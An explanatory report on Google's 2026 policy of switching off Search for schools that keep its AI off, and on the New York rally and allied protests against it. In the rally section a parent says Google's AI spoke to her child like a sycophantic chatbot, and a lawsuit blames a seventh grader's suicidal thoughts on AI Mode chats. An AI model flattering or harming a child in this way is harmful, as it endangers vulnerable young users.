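# The November 2026 protest at Google's Hudson Square offices in New York City

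## Google's AI in schools and the policy of November 3, 2026

On Wednesday, November 11, 2026, parents, children, educators, comics creators and elected officials rallied outside Google's offices at 550 Washington Street in Manhattan to protest the company's artificial intelligence in public schools. On November 3, Google had announced that schools that keep its AI turned off for students would also lose Google Search.

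### How a school uses Google

*Google will cut off search access for students* (Ortutay, 2026), an Associated Press (AP) article, described Google as by far the dominant provider of education technology to US schools. Pupils sign in with an account that their school or district creates and controls, which Google calls a K-12 student account (K-12 means kindergarten through twelfth grade, roughly ages five to eighteen). The account gives them access to Docs for writing, Sheets for spreadsheets, Drive for storing files, and Google Classroom, where teachers share assignments and pupils keep track of them. Google says that 150 million students and teachers use Classroom worldwide. Many pupils work on a school-provided Chromebook, a laptop built around Google's Chrome browser.

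Someone at the school or district, usually in the IT department, has the administrator's login. *Advancing education*, Google's page for schools, advertises that one administrator can set policies and block malicious sites on all the Chromebooks. Administrators turn individual services on or off on a website called the Admin Console. To turn off YouTube, for example, the administrator signs in, opens the list of apps, chooses "Additional Google Services", finds YouTube and sets it to "OFF for everyone". YouTube publishes these steps for schools and says that it is off by default for K-12 accounts. So before November 2026, Google already had a service that stayed off in schools until an administrator turned it on.

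When Google introduced separate rules for school accounts of users under 18, 9to5Google reported that primary and secondary pupils would get a restricted version of its services unless an administrator chose otherwise. In Chrome, the filter on explicit search results would be on by default, and Guest and Incognito modes would be off. This matters to the argument over Search because a pupil on a school machine ordinarily cannot leave the account by opening a private window, so the administrator's settings largely determine what the child gets during the school day. The November policy does not cover personal accounts on family computers.

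Google's AI reaches pupils by two routes. One is Gemini, the name of both a family of AI models and the chatbot that Google builds on them. Schools can offer the chatbot, a companion product called Gemini Notebook, and features inside Classroom called Gemini in Classroom. Administrators can turn these on or off. According to Google's help pages for administrators, a pupil under 18 can use them in Classroom only if the pupil's role is "Student", Gemini in Classroom is on, and Gemini, Gemini Notebook or both are on.

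The other route is Search. AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that appear above the list of links, and AI Mode lets the user converse with an AI instead of reading a list. Before the new policy, no parent, student or administrator could turn off the AI inside Google Search, according to *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools*, a guide from Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for children. A district that rejected the chatbot could therefore still have AI answers at the top of its students' search results.

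### How Gemini reached younger pupils

Until August 2026, Google turned on Gemini in Classroom only for students aged 18 and over. That month it opened the chatbot to students of every age through a new tab in Classroom. *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026), an Education Week article, reports that children could use it to turn course materials into flashcards, make practice quizzes and study guides, ask for help with math and writing assignments, and generate images.

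Jiang qualifies "all students" further down. The tab appeared only in districts that had already given students access to the Gemini app or Gemini Notebook, and Gemini stayed off in districts that had switched it off. Some younger pupils already had limited access before August. The age limit changed, and the chatbot became more prominent because it was now inside the program where children do their homework.

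Google said it had given schools time by announcing the plan in June, and that administrators could turn Gemini off whenever they liked. But Michael Martin, the principal of Plymouth High School in Ohio, learned of the change from a news story. Justin Reich, who studies education technology at MIT, told Jiang that districts normally set aside time to evaluate a new feature, but this time had to decide almost immediately whether to prohibit one. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said the rollout "defaults to adoption rather than permission."

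Google's rivals placed tighter limits on students' access to their chatbots. Microsoft's Copilot was off by default for school pupils, and administrators could turn it on only for those aged 13 and over. OpenAI kept students out of its free workspace for teachers, and its version of ChatGPT for teenagers ran on personal accounts. Anthropic barred minors from Claude. By September 1, when Jiang's article appeared, Gemini was the only AI chatbot open to K-12 students of all ages.

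But within days, the country's two largest school districts, New York City and Los Angeles, announced in early September that they would temporarily ban generative AI (systems that write text or make images on request) for elementary and middle school pupils.

### What Google announced

Google published its new policy on November 3 in *Designing responsible AI for learning*, a blog post by Chris Phillips (2026), Google's vice president and general manager for education. The post names Gemini, Gemini Notebook, Gemini in Classroom and Google Search. All four will be "entirely off" for pupils' school accounts until an administrator switches them on, according to a sentence that Schwartz (2026) quoted the same morning in *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools*.

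Phillips's list included Gemini *in* Classroom, meaning the AI features inside Classroom, but not Classroom itself. CBS News' *Google to end search access for schools that block its AI tools* (2026) was less precise and gave Classroom as an example of the AI tools in question. Ross (2026), an educator who has promoted classroom technology since 1994, confirms in the guide *How Will Google’s New AI Search Policy Affect Schools?* that pupils keep Classroom, Docs, Sheets and Drive whatever their district decides.

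The default also applies to everyone, including districts with no view on AI. If a district's administrator never opens the relevant page of the Admin Console, Search will be switched off for its pupils along with the three Gemini products. Headlines about schools that "reject" or "block" AI suggested, wrongly, that a school has to act to lose Search. In August, inaction could instead bring a chatbot into Classroom.

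Phillips described the link between Search and AI, which caused most of the anger, in an interview with the New York Times. "Search and A.I. are deeply integrated," he said, according to an extract in Slashdot's *Google Will Turn Off Search For Schools That Reject AI* (2026). He added that students at schools that have banned AI will not have Search, and will see a message from their school telling them it is unavailable.

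Schools will get individual controls for Google's different tools, according to an AP report cited by Sunny K S (2026) in *Accept AI or Lose Search?*. An administrator should therefore be able to turn on Search and leave the Gemini chatbot off, but cannot turn off the AI inside Search. Because Google now builds AI into Search, a school that bans all AI loses Search too. McNeal (2026), in *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI*, wrote more broadly that schools restricting access to Google's AI tools would lose Search, which implied that they had to accept all of the tools or none.

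Sunny K S and Ross both describe two versions of Search that administrators will choose between. One is the familiar product, with AI Overviews and open-ended AI chat. The other replaces the open-ended chat with Guided Learning, a tutoring mode that asks pupils questions instead of giving them the answer. Both include AI, and Google has not announced a version without it. Ross advises districts to confirm these options before planning around them. The options come from press reports, and Google has not yet published the final settings.

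Nearly every account gives the start date as "early 2027", which Rojas (2026) traces to the New York Times in *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide*. Google told the newspaper that it expected the change to start then, but it had not given schools an exact date. In the post, Phillips promised only that Google would share more specifics with schools "in the coming months", ahead of the change.

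### What a seventh-grader can open

A twelve-year-old seventh grader, for example, might be signed in on a school Chromebook in a district that had allowed its students to use Gemini and Gemini Notebook before the autumn.

| | Before the change | After, if the administrator turns everything on | After, if the administrator turns nothing on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom, Docs, Sheets, Drive | Open | Open | Open |
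| Gemini and Gemini Notebook | Open | Open | Off |
| Gemini tab in Classroom | Open | Open | Off |
| Google Search | Open, with AI Overviews unless the district hides them | Open, in one of two versions, both with AI | Off, with a message that it is unavailable |
| Other search engines | Whatever the district permits | Whatever the district permits | Whatever the district permits |

Suppose a class is writing book reports. Before the change, a pupil who typed the book's title into Google got an AI-written summary, followed by links. If the administrator says yes and picks the Guided Learning version, the same search should bring up prompts that help the pupil think the book through. If the administrator says no, the pupil sees the notice and has to use another search engine or the library. In either case, the pupil still writes the report in Docs and hands it in through Classroom.

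A cautious district will probably want something between the last two columns, with Search on and the three Gemini products off. That seventh-grader would have no chatbot in Classroom but would still see AI on the search results page.

New York City's schools are months into a one-year moratorium on student-facing generative AI, meaning tools that pupils use directly, so a seventh-grader there should already be without Gemini. For that student, the policy changes only the Search row of the table. The student loses access to Search unless the city turns on a product that includes generative AI, even though it has just decided to keep that age group away from the technology.

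### Other search engines, and other ways round

The policy covers only Google's own services, so a school that loses Google Search can still send its pupils to a competitor. One Slashdot reader listed DuckDuckGo, Startpage, Dogpile and Bing as alternatives. Ross agrees that pupils can still do internet research without Google Search, but warns that a district has to check each alternative for AI features of its own, for privacy, and for whether it works with the school's other systems.

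Rubin's article *Google Says Schools Can’t Have Search Without AI*, published on November 19 by the education news site EdSurge, cites a New York Times report that the large school districts of New York City, Los Angeles and Chicago were all considering whether to drop Google for other search engines. Neither New York nor Chicago answered Rubin's questions about it.

Some districts had been removing the AI from Google's results themselves since well before November. Fairfax County in Virginia, the ninth-largest district in the country, built a browser plug-in that hides AI-generated answers from students. In Michigan, Jim Tyler, the technology director of Niles Community Schools, wrote a free Chrome extension called Hide AI Overview, which removes the summaries and AI Mode and leaves the links. According to its instructions, administrators can install it across a district and stop pupils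 from turning it off, but it can break when Google changes its search page, which happens frequently. Securly, a company that sells web filters to schools, announced on November 4 that its filter now blocks both AI Overviews and AI Mode. The Los Angeles district told Rubin that it had disabled AI Overviews, and it has reportedly used a third-party app to do so since September (Merod, 2026, *How are schools responding to Google’s AI Search controversy?*).

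Presumably a district could keep doing this in 2027 by turning Search on in the Admin Console and then filtering out the AI. It would then rely on software that has to be updated every time Google redesigns its page, and small districts may have nobody to do that.

### Google's stated reasons

Phillips's main argument was that "schools should have control over AI in their classrooms." He presented the change as the result of listening to schools, teachers, leading researchers and policymakers, and wrote that it was meant to give school leaders the "control and confidence" to use AI in class however they choose. CBS News reported that Google had surveyed administrators and teachers beforehand.

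For the three Gemini products, the policy addresses Torney's complaint about August, which was that schools had to opt out. From 2027 they will have to opt in, a real concession that brings Google closer to Microsoft's practice with Copilot. Administrators also get a switch for the AI in Search, which they never had before, but it turns off the links as well.

Google gives a technical reason, that Search and AI are deeply integrated. Ross replies that this explains why Google bundles the two but does not establish that a version without generative AI is impossible. The plug-ins offer some support for Ross's argument. If a district technology director in Michigan can produce a results page with links and no summary, Google presumably can too. This does not prove the point, because hiding an AI answer is easier than running a search engine without AI, and AI may also help produce the links,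 which a plug-in does not change. But schools were trying to get a page of links without a written answer on top, and Google has not backed its claim with an explanation of why it could not offer that.

The remaining reason is educational. A Google spokesperson told Rubin that the company hears the concerns of parents and teachers "about students using AI to shortcut learning" and shares their goal. Its answer is Guided Learning. For example, Phillips wrote in the post, a pupil who pastes a complex physics problem into Search, or asks it for help with a book report, will see prompts for working through the material step by step. Google planned to pilot this in selected US schools later in November and then expand to other districts. The version inside Classroom began rolling out worldwide immediately for schools that already had Gemini turned on.

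Google backs this with two randomized trials, which Rojas summarizes. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, ran the larger one with the organization Fab AI and Sierra Leone's education ministry. It followed 1,763 junior secondary students in 12 schools for eight weeks. Those who used Guided Learning in Gemini gained 0.258 standard deviations in math over the control group, which the researchers equate to 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. In the other trial, more than 300 University of Tokyo students had half a day to study statistics. Those with ordinary online resources improved by 5.3 percentage points, and those who also had Guided Learning improved by 8.1. Google had not published the full report on the Tokyo trial when it briefed reporters.

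The Sierra Leone result is a large effect for eight weeks, and it gives Google a serious case that an AI tutor can help children learn, although the researchers noted that pupils who started out stronger in math gained most. The evidence is only indirectly relevant to a school deciding about Search, because neither trial involved American schoolchildren and both tested a tutor. The trials provide no evidence for AI Overviews, which give pupils an answer and remain part of one of the two versions of Search that an administrator can turn on.

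### Theories about the motive

Many people outside Google thought the company must have had other reasons for the policy, and by November 13 the question had become a news story. In *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?*, Carrillo (2026) collected theories for the public radio network NPR and described parents and educators as frustrated and wondering about Google's motivations. The theories critics put forward that month are inferences from Google's conduct, and several come from people who campaign against its products.

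Josh Golin, who directs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told the AP that Google's technology in schools is about "developing lifetime brand loyalty." That would explain why a company might want twelve-year-olds using Gemini. It fits less well with Google's decision to switch Gemini off by default in every American school, which must lose it at least some young users.

A second theory avoids that difficulty by focusing on Search. An education technology critic quoted in *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access* (Rogelberg, 2026), a Fortune report, said Google was "doubling down" to try to force people to use AI. Lina Khan, the former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, wrote that Google was using a search monopoly to coerce schools, and New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said much the same. On this theory, a district can do without a chatbot more easily than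 it can do without Google, so tying the two together gives administrators a reason to accept AI. The separate controls weaken this argument a little, because turning on Search brings in AI Overviews or Guided Learning but leaves the chatbot off. Sunny K S also cautions that such charges are political criticism and that nobody has found the policy illegal.

Kelly Gonez, a member of the Los Angeles school board, suspects that Google was retaliating. "The timing is not coincidental," she told a committee meeting on November 13, saying that the two largest districts had taken a stand against AI and one of the largest technology companies had answered that they have to have it. The policy came two months after the bans of early September. That timing is consistent with retaliation, but equally consistent with Google's account that it was responding to schools' complaints about what happened in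 August.

Rubin also found support for that more charitable reading among education nonprofits that campaign for responsible technology in schools. They thought Google, a dominant supplier, had finally given districts the off switch they had asked for, but had explained it poorly. Tammy Wincup, the chief executive of Securly, also took the policy as a sign that Google had listened. She said the size of the reaction surprised her, since companies like hers had for decades been "having to hack all of these pieces" to make them fit for schools. Securly sells such fixes, so it benefits when Google leaves filtering to others. But her reading accounts for Gemini being off until a school asks for it, which the hostile theories struggle to explain.

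## The rally outside 550 Washington Street

Parents' groups held the New York rally on Wednesday, November 11, eight days after the announcement. They had scheduled it for 3 pm outside a Google office building in Hudson Square, on the lower west side of Manhattan. About 50 people came, according to *New Yorkers protest Google's "A.i." policies for schools* (Pak, 2026), a photo report published the next morning that gives the fullest account of the afternoon.

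The building at 550 Washington Street, known as St. John's Terminal, used to be a rail freight terminal. Google opened it in 2024 as its New York headquarters, mainly for sales and partnerships staff. The company's headquarters is in Mountain View, California, so Pak's name for the building, "the Google HQ", is accurate only within New York.

### Calling a rally in a few days

An existing group, AI Moratorium for NYC Schools (AIM for NYC, or the Moratorium Coalition), called the rally. In *A Week Inside*, a blog post for Fairplay, Clancy recalls forming a coalition in 2025 to demand a moratorium. Clancy wrote that, at the time of the post, New York's schools allowed any AI tool in any classroom as long as it met privacy standards that Clancy considered dubious. At the end of April 2026, parents, teachers and students protested in the streets and at school board meetings. So by November the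 organizers had a network of people who had protested before.

The coalition announced the new rally in *Tell Google* (2026), an event page on Action Network, a website that campaign groups use to recruit supporters. It gave two immediate reasons, both from "last week". One was Google's announcement on the Tuesday, which the coalition called blackmail. The other was a lawsuit filed on the Thursday by a seventh grader's family, who blame the girl's suicidal thoughts on months of chats in Google's AI Mode on a school Chromebook.

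The coalition probably did not write the words "last week" before the weekend of November 7 and 8, so the public had about four days' notice at most, unless an earlier version of the page was already online.

Four Norms, a website that offers parents templates for collective campaigns, included the New York event in a national list titled *No Big Tech Bullies in Our Schools Protest, November 11*. The list went up on November 9, two days before the rallies, with Google offices in six cities and eight organizing groups. It looks hurried. The Chicago address still had a placeholder for the ZIP code, and the organizers offered to add any other city where somebody near a Google office could gather "a few parents with signs". They also dated the lawsuit to the day after Google's announcement, which would be Wednesday, but the Moratorium Coalition's date of Thursday fits better with the Reuters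 story that Pak links to, which is dated November 5.

By then Google had already "partially backtracked" after the backlash, Eng (2026) reported in *Chicago parents protest Google's AI school policy*, an Axios preview of the Chicago rally. Eng wrote that the company had retreated on Gemini, presumably a reference to the separate controls that the AP reported, but not on AI Overviews. Four Norms' summary of the policy, accept Google's AI or lose Google Search, was therefore out of date about Gemini but still right about Search.

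November 11 was Veterans Day, a public holiday. Four Norms pointed out that many students would be off school and told parents to bring them, with homemade signs. The 3 pm start in New York might have suited parents on an ordinary Wednesday too, but the holiday allowed the Cambridge organizers to start at 11 am.

### The speeches

Pak does not describe the afternoon in chronological order. The photographs' file names include what appear to be sequential numbers from the camera, which suggest the order of the photographs but not their times.

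Judging by the pictures, the press interviews came first. In the earliest picture, a man from the Moratorium Coalition holds a sign that quotes Mayor Mamdani as he talks to a reporter from 1010 WINS, a New York news radio station. A few frames later, Elyssa East of Distraction Free Schools, one of the groups taking part, speaks into a microphone from the television station ABC 7. East's T-shirt and the banner behind some of the speakers both read "KEEP AI OUT OF OUR SCHOOLS".

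David Siffert, newly elected to the State Assembly, then took the bullhorn and talked about the need to regulate AI in schools. Siffert was not particularly troubled by the prospect of losing Google Search, saying schools could get rid of Google entirely and find other search services. This response differed from the coalition's charge of blackmail, because a threat to withhold Search works only on a district that thinks it needs Google, and New York's district was reportedly considering alternatives.

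State Senator Andrew Gounardes said he was radicalized against education technology when his own children started school. He is promoting the New York Focus Act, a bill to regulate screens, AI and educational technology in schools. After him, Naomi Sacks and Ethan Sacks spoke for Comix Action, the group through which comics creators joined the rally. Ethan held the microphone for Naomi.

Kelly Clancy, who had written the Fairplay post, spoke for the Moratorium Coalition with one of her children hugging her. She talked about the girl in the lawsuit, then said Google's AI had talked to her own child like a sycophantic chatbot instead of just returning results. Pak's paraphrase places this in "Google Classroom's 'A.i.' search", which treats two products as one. Clancy most likely meant AI Mode in Search, because the coalition had been telling parents that it came with every pupil's account in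 the city. This is one parent's account, summarized by a bystander, so it cannot show how often Google's AI behaves like that with children.

Clancy then held the microphone for a four-year-old girl, who said she didn't want AI to replace her school. Pak calls her the youngest speaker at any of the coalition's rallies.

Children were a large part of the rally, running around among the adults and handing out flyers. Two of them had drawn their own signs against AI in their school, one with a small mouse on it. Another child's sign read "GOOGLE MAKES YOU STOOPID", with eyes drawn in the two O's, and a baby in a stroller had a placard for the Focus Act. Two adults from Class Struggle Education Workers carried signs that also attacked the city's teachers' union for working with AI companies.

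Construction workers across the street cheered while Siffert was speaking, and in the photograph the people behind him are smiling toward the workers. Pak concluded, "Everyone hates 'A.i.'!", but one crew's cheers are too little evidence for that claim.

### How far to trust the account

Pak openly supports the rally. Pak puts "A.i." in quotation marks throughout the report, praises the "fantastic vibes" and asks readers to tell the mayor to cancel planned AI trials in high schools. The report appeared on Photo Book NYC, a photography site with paid subscriptions and a tip jar. The photographer is probably the Greg Pak who writes comics, including Marvel's *Planet Hulk*. If so, Pak works in the same field as the comics creators at the rally, but it is unclear whether Pak belongs to Comix Action or any of the other groups.

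The man with the Mamdani sign is called Craig Everett in the caption but Craig Garrett in the same photograph's description.

The count of about 50 is still fairly believable. A sympathetic observer who wanted to mislead would have had reason to give a bigger number, and Pak published a wide shot of the crowd that readers can check it against. But the number is rough, because Pak does not say whether it includes the toddlers, and people may have come and gone. Four Norms had encouraged parents to bring their neighbors with the line "Ten parents with signs is a story. Fifty is a movement." The New York rally roughly met that generous standard if children are counted. The gathering was tiny compared with the enrollment of the country's largest school district, and the turnout doesn't show what most of the city's parents think. The national list gave two days' public notice, which may have kept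 the number down. The holiday could have helped or hurt, since some families travel.

The photographs are stronger evidence than the commentary. They show that Gounardes, Siffert, Clancy and the others were there and spoke, and that ABC 7 and 1010 WINS each sent someone to interview protesters, but not what either outlet broadcast. A report from either outlet could help check Pak's number and the paraphrased speeches, for which Pak is the only witness here. It is also unclear how long the rally lasted, whether police attended, and whether anyone from Google came out to meet the protesters.

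### The other rallies that day

New York's was the second of the six rallies on Four Norms' list to begin, if all of them kept to their schedules.

| City | Planned start, local time | New York time | Google office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge, Massachusetts | 11:00 am | 11:00 am | 355 Main Street |
| New York | 3:00 pm | 3:00 pm | 550 Washington Street |
| Portland, Oregon | 1:00 pm | 4:00 pm | 555 SW Morrison Street |
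| Chicago | 4:00 pm | 5:00 pm | 309 N Morgan Street |
| Boulder, Colorado | 4:00 pm | 6:00 pm | 2930 Pearl Street |
| Los Angeles (Venice) | 3:30 pm | 6:30 pm | 340 Main Street |

These were plans, but Pak later reported that similar rallies took place in the five other cities and in a seventh, Durham, which was not on the list. Durham's organizers may have taken up the late offer to join. Pak was in New York that afternoon, so the information must be second-hand. The report gives no turnout for any of these rallies. The Cambridge rally is better supported, because Pak links to a Boston Globe story about it dated the same day.

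The Cambridge organizers had published the most detailed program in *RSVP Google Rally* (2026), a sign-up page built with Google Forms. People would gather at 11 am at the Entrepreneur Walk of Fame in Kendall Square and walk one building over to Google's office half an hour later. There they would observe a moment of silence for veterans and hear speeches on the sidewalk, then chant, hold signs and get lunch before finishing at 1 pm. The only speaker named in advance was Matt Bach, president of the Massachusetts Teachers Association (MTA). In New York, by contrast, some protesters came partly to criticize their union.

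In Chicago, parents, students and teachers planned to protest, according to CBS News' *Protest against AI in schools, search block planned outside Google's Chicago office*. Eng reports that they planned to rally at Mary Bartelme Park at 3 pm, then protest outside Google's office in the Fulton Market district at 4 pm. Cassie Creswell of Illinois Families for Public Schools, the local organizer, told Eng that it was "fundamentally problematic" for a for-profit company to dictate how technology operates in schools.

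The Chicago protesters had to persuade their own school board as well as Google. Unlike New York and Los Angeles, Chicago had no moratorium, and it was using at least one AI-assisted reading program. Earlier in the year, its school system had dropped a plan to bring Gemini into high school classrooms, and officials told Eng they had not yet decided how to respond to Google's new policy. At least 11 people who had just won seats on the board had signed a pledge to support a three-year moratorium on generative AI. Karen Zaccor, a reelected member, was working with parents' groups on a resolution about AI, screen time and privacy to bring to the board in the coming months.

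Eng also asked Google about the protest and why it would not offer schools a search engine without AI. Google answered neither question and referred Eng to a blog post that, Eng wrote, did not address the second one.

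## The groups that joined and the position of the unions

Pak named seven groups in the New York crowd besides the Moratorium Coalition: two parents' groups (Distraction Free Schools and Schools Beyond Screens), Alliance for Quality Education, New York Communities for Change, Comix Action, Class Struggle Education Workers and Librarians Equal Equity. About 50 people were present, so most of these groups can only have sent a few people each. Pak used the phrase "groups like", so the list may be incomplete.

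Four Norms credited eight groups with organizing the national day. Four of them also joined the New York rally: the Moratorium Coalition, Comix Action, Schools Beyond Screens and the Distraction Free Schools Policy Project. The other four were Illinois Families for Public Schools, Massachusetts AI Action Network, OR Unplugged and Turning Life On. Alliance for Quality Education, Librarians Equal Equity, Class Struggle Education Workers and New York Communities for Change appear only in Pak's report, so they joined the New York rally but probably did not help organize the national day.

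### The Moratorium Coalition

According to Clancy, the coalition formed in 2025. Its demand for an AI moratorium was public by December 22 of that year, when the blog NYC Public School Parents (2025) posted a memo urging the incoming mayor, Zohran Mamdani, to make a moratorium a top priority of his first 100 days. The signers included the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy, Class Size Matters and Alliance for Quality Education. They compared AI to cellphones, writing that the ban on phones in schools had been a great success but came ten years too late.

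A petition, *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, used much of the same text. Nearly 2,000 people had signed it by the time of an April rally at City Hall, according to a release published by Class Size Matters. The count later passed 4,000, according to MORE-UFT, a group of teachers in the coalition. The number of signatures is a better measure of the coalition's reach than the turnout on November 11, though signing a petition takes less effort than attending a protest.

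By spring the AI Moratorium Coalition had a broad membership. Its March 24 release, which rejected the city's new guidance on AI in schools, listed privacy and class-size campaigners, the Coalition for Racially Just Public Schools, MORE-UFT, Climate Families NYC and NYC-DSA Tech Action, which belongs to the city's chapter of the Democratic Socialists of America (AI Moratorium Coalition, 2026). Clancy was one of the release's four press contacts, for the parents' group PACES. Many of these people were on friendly terms with the new mayor. *Mamdani allies urge him to issue moratorium on AI in schools* (Touré, 2026), a Politico report on the April rally, described the mayor's allies pressing him for a two-year pause.

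Climate Families NYC seems to have a larger role in the coalition than an ordinary member. Pak and Four Norms both link to the coalition through a page on the Climate Families website, and Liat Olenick of Climate Families was another of the March press contacts. After the April rally, the photographer thanked the group as an organizer (Pak (2026), in *Photos from the Rally for an A.I. Moratorium in NYC Schools, 04-16-2026*). It is unclear whether Climate Families founded the coalition or pays for any of it.

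The campaign is about homework, but its host is a climate group. The connection is the electricity and water that AI data centers use. *Tell Google*, the coalition's call to the November rally, listed pollution and warming from very large data centers among its reasons, after children's data and mental health. The PACES newsletter *The City's AI Guidance Throws Kids to the Wolves* argued that the education department's approach was incompatible with Mamdani's campaign commitment to "Green and Healthy Schools".

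In September the coalition got half of what it had asked for, a one-year ban on most AI programs in city schools. Google's announcement then put that win at risk, so the coalition reacted within days. In *NYC schools' standoff with Google over AI raises prospect of no search* (Gould, 2026), an article for the local news site Gothamist, Clancy said it would be "incredibly difficult" to disentangle the school system from Google, "and that's what they're betting on." The city has 1.3 million Chromebooks, and all three of Clancy's children have to use Google Classroom.

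### Parents, librarians and community organizers

Jodi Carreon, a mother in Southern California, runs Schools Beyond Screens, part of a parent-led movement for limits on classroom technology. According to Carrillo, Carreon was excited when she first read that Google was letting schools turn off AI for students. But eight days later, her group helped organize protests against the same announcement. "Parents are angry," Carreon told Carrillo. These parents wanted schools to be able to turn off AI, so they presumably objected because they learned that doing so would also turn off Search.

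Distraction Free Schools came to New York to promote a bill, the New York Focus Act. Elyssa East's sign carried the slogan "Less Distraction More Focus" and the address of the bill's campaign site. For this group and Schools Beyond Screens, concern about AI grew out of an older argument over how much of the school day children should spend looking at a screen, while Clancy's group organized around AI from the start.

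Alliance for Quality Education, which campaigns for better-funded public schools in New York State, had signed the December memo and appeared in the March list, so it was already a member of the coalition. Librarians Equal Equity's connection to the coalition is less clear. Pak quotes nobody from the group, and it is not among the members named in the March release. But the coalition had been making an argument that would appeal to school librarians. Clancy told Gould that losing Google Search was an "exciting opportunity" to teach children the fundamentals of research, and suggested that the city spend money on school libraries and books instead of so much on Google.

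New York Communities for Change, a community organizing group, took part in the rally and in another protest the same week. On Monday, November 9, its members joined Climate Defenders and Planet Over Profit in occupying the New York lobby of Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, to protest AI billionaires and the company's planned sale of shares to the public. About a dozen people went inside and another dozen or two stayed on the street, according to *Activists take over the Anthropic lobby in NYC* (Pak, 2026). Police arrived after about fifteen minutes, and five protesters stayed, knowing that officers would arrest them.

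So this group opposes the AI industry, in schools and elsewhere. That makes it an awkward ally for a parent who only wants AI removed from Google's search results. It also put the group on course for conflict with the teachers' unions, which announced an agreement with Anthropic the next morning.

### Why comics creators came

Comix Action (2026) describes itself as "NYC comics creatives against authoritarianism and for community action." It belongs to the No Kings Coalition, which organized the large national demonstrations of that name. In October it co-hosted an online "No Kings Comic-Con" to encourage early voting.

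Artists had explained in June why they were joining the schools campaign, in an open letter to Mamdani organized by the Moratorium Coalition. The letter opens "As writers, musicians, visual artists, filmmakers, photographers, actors, directors, designers, comedians, and allied tradespeople" and demands a two-year moratorium. Nearly 500 people had signed by late June, according to ArtDependence's *NYC Artists, Writers, and Creatives call for a Moratorium on AI* (2026), and MORE-UFT later put the figure at almost a thousand. The signers included the photographers Nan Goldin and Laurie Simmons and the artist Molly Crabapple, according to Farfan's *Hundreds of Artists Ask NYC Mayor to Ban AI in Schools* (2026) in the art magazine Hyperallergic.

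The artists asked the mayor to "protect New York City's creative future." This is an argument about children, because the city's next generation of writers and illustrators is now in its classrooms, and pupils who have a machine produce a story or picture get less practice at making one. MORE-UFT makes a similar point more bluntly, listing the loss of "individual student voice" among AI's harms. The complaint is fairly concrete for a comics artist because Gemini's tab in Classroom can generate images.

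Self-interest probably plays a part too. Illustrators compete with image generators for work, and a school system that teaches children to get their pictures from Google is training future customers for those generators. People signed the June letter as members of their trades, not as parents, though many are presumably both. Comix Action's speakers may not have made these same points in November.

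### Whether any union joined

No recognized bargaining union (one that negotiates pay and conditions with an employer) appears among the sponsors of the New York rally. None is listed on the coalition's event page, among Four Norms' eight national organizers or in Pak's list of groups in the crowd. The absent unions include the UFT, which represents the city's public school teachers, and its national parent, the AFT. A union could have endorsed the rally elsewhere, but no endorsement has been found.

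Union members were part of the campaign. MORE-UFT, a caucus within the UFT that competes with the union's leadership, says its members belong to the Moratorium Coalition. Martina Meijer of MORE-UFT was a press contact for the coalition in March. But a caucus cannot commit its union to anything, so the "UFT" in its name does not mean that the union joined the coalition.

MORE-UFT objects to AI partly because of its effect on teachers' work. It says AI undermines the profession, and it opposes AI writing tools that it says teachers are under pressure to adopt. It also asks what would stop companies from raising the price of a product that is now free once schools depend on it. Google's announcement was about Search, not price, but it gave that worry some support because Google had changed the terms of a service that schools already relied on. Pak does not list MORE-UFT among the groups at the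 November rally, so it is unknown whether any of its members attended.

Class Struggle Education Workers attended, partly to protest against the UFT. Pak photographed two of its members, Clara and Grace. One sign read "UFT: stop the collaboration with AI-tycoons" and called for "workers control of tech". The other denounced a "Google dictatorship" and carried the name of Revolutionary Internationalist Youth. Both signs use the language of the revolutionary left, and workers' control would go much further than the moratorium the coalition wants. Under a moratorium, Google would still own its software and the city would decide when to let it back in, while workers' control would take that decision away from both.

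The Cambridge protest came closer to having a union's support. Its announced speaker was the president of the Massachusetts Teachers Association, which is a stronger sign of support than a union member carrying a placard. But the association was not on the national list of organizers.

### The agreement with Anthropic

The two women with the signs were objecting to the teachers unions' very recent deal with Anthropic. Pak wrote that Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, had touted the deal "the very morning of the rally". *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (Modan, 2026) reports that the AFT and UFT announced it the day before, on Tuesday, November 10, and that it took effect the same day. Weingarten may have promoted it again on Wednesday.

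AFT (2026) described the agreement as legally binding and enforceable in thousands of American schools. It applies automatically to Anthropic's existing agreements with districts that use Claude for Teachers, a version of the chatbot that Anthropic launched in July and gives free to verified school staff. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions sign binding AI safety and privacy agreement with Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes the union's release, sets out the main terms:

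- Anthropic may use student data only for authorized educational purposes, and may never sell it or use it for targeted advertising. Schools decide how long to keep it and when to delete it.
- Educators remain in charge of teaching and of other decisions with consequences for students.
- Anthropic must explain in plain language how its products work, what data they collect and where they fall short.

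These terms are based on the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), a 29-page document that Microsoft had accepted in September. The first of its ten principles forbids a company to train its models on anything that students or teachers type, upload or receive, even with the names removed, apart from a narrow exception for safety and security. Companies may still use anonymous technical data to fix and improve their products, but not to train generative models. The agreement lapses after two years unless both sides renew it in writing. Anthropic's automatic coverage is an improvement on the September text, which requires a district to ask for the protections.

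The unions' case for bargaining is that there is no law in place and a bill may take years, while a contract protects children now. Michael Mulgrew, the UFT's president, said that teachers' unions were working to hold AI companies accountable themselves because the federal government had not stepped in. At the September briefing, Weingarten said she wanted the terms to become "an industry standard" and promised to "keep fighting" for federal and state rules as well (Education Week (2026)). She had called the Microsoft version "iron-clad", with "real teeth", according to Fortune (2026).

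The AFT is not enthusiastic about children using chatbots either, and Claude for Teachers is a tool for adults. In the summer of 2025 the union wanted a "seat at the table" with technology companies (Sparks, 2026), but by May 2026 it was pushing to keep much student AI out of the classroom. Its ten-point plan that month called for banning student-facing AI in elementary schools, screens through second grade, and "social companion" chatbots for children under 16. For a seven-year-old, that is close to what the Moratorium Coalition wants.

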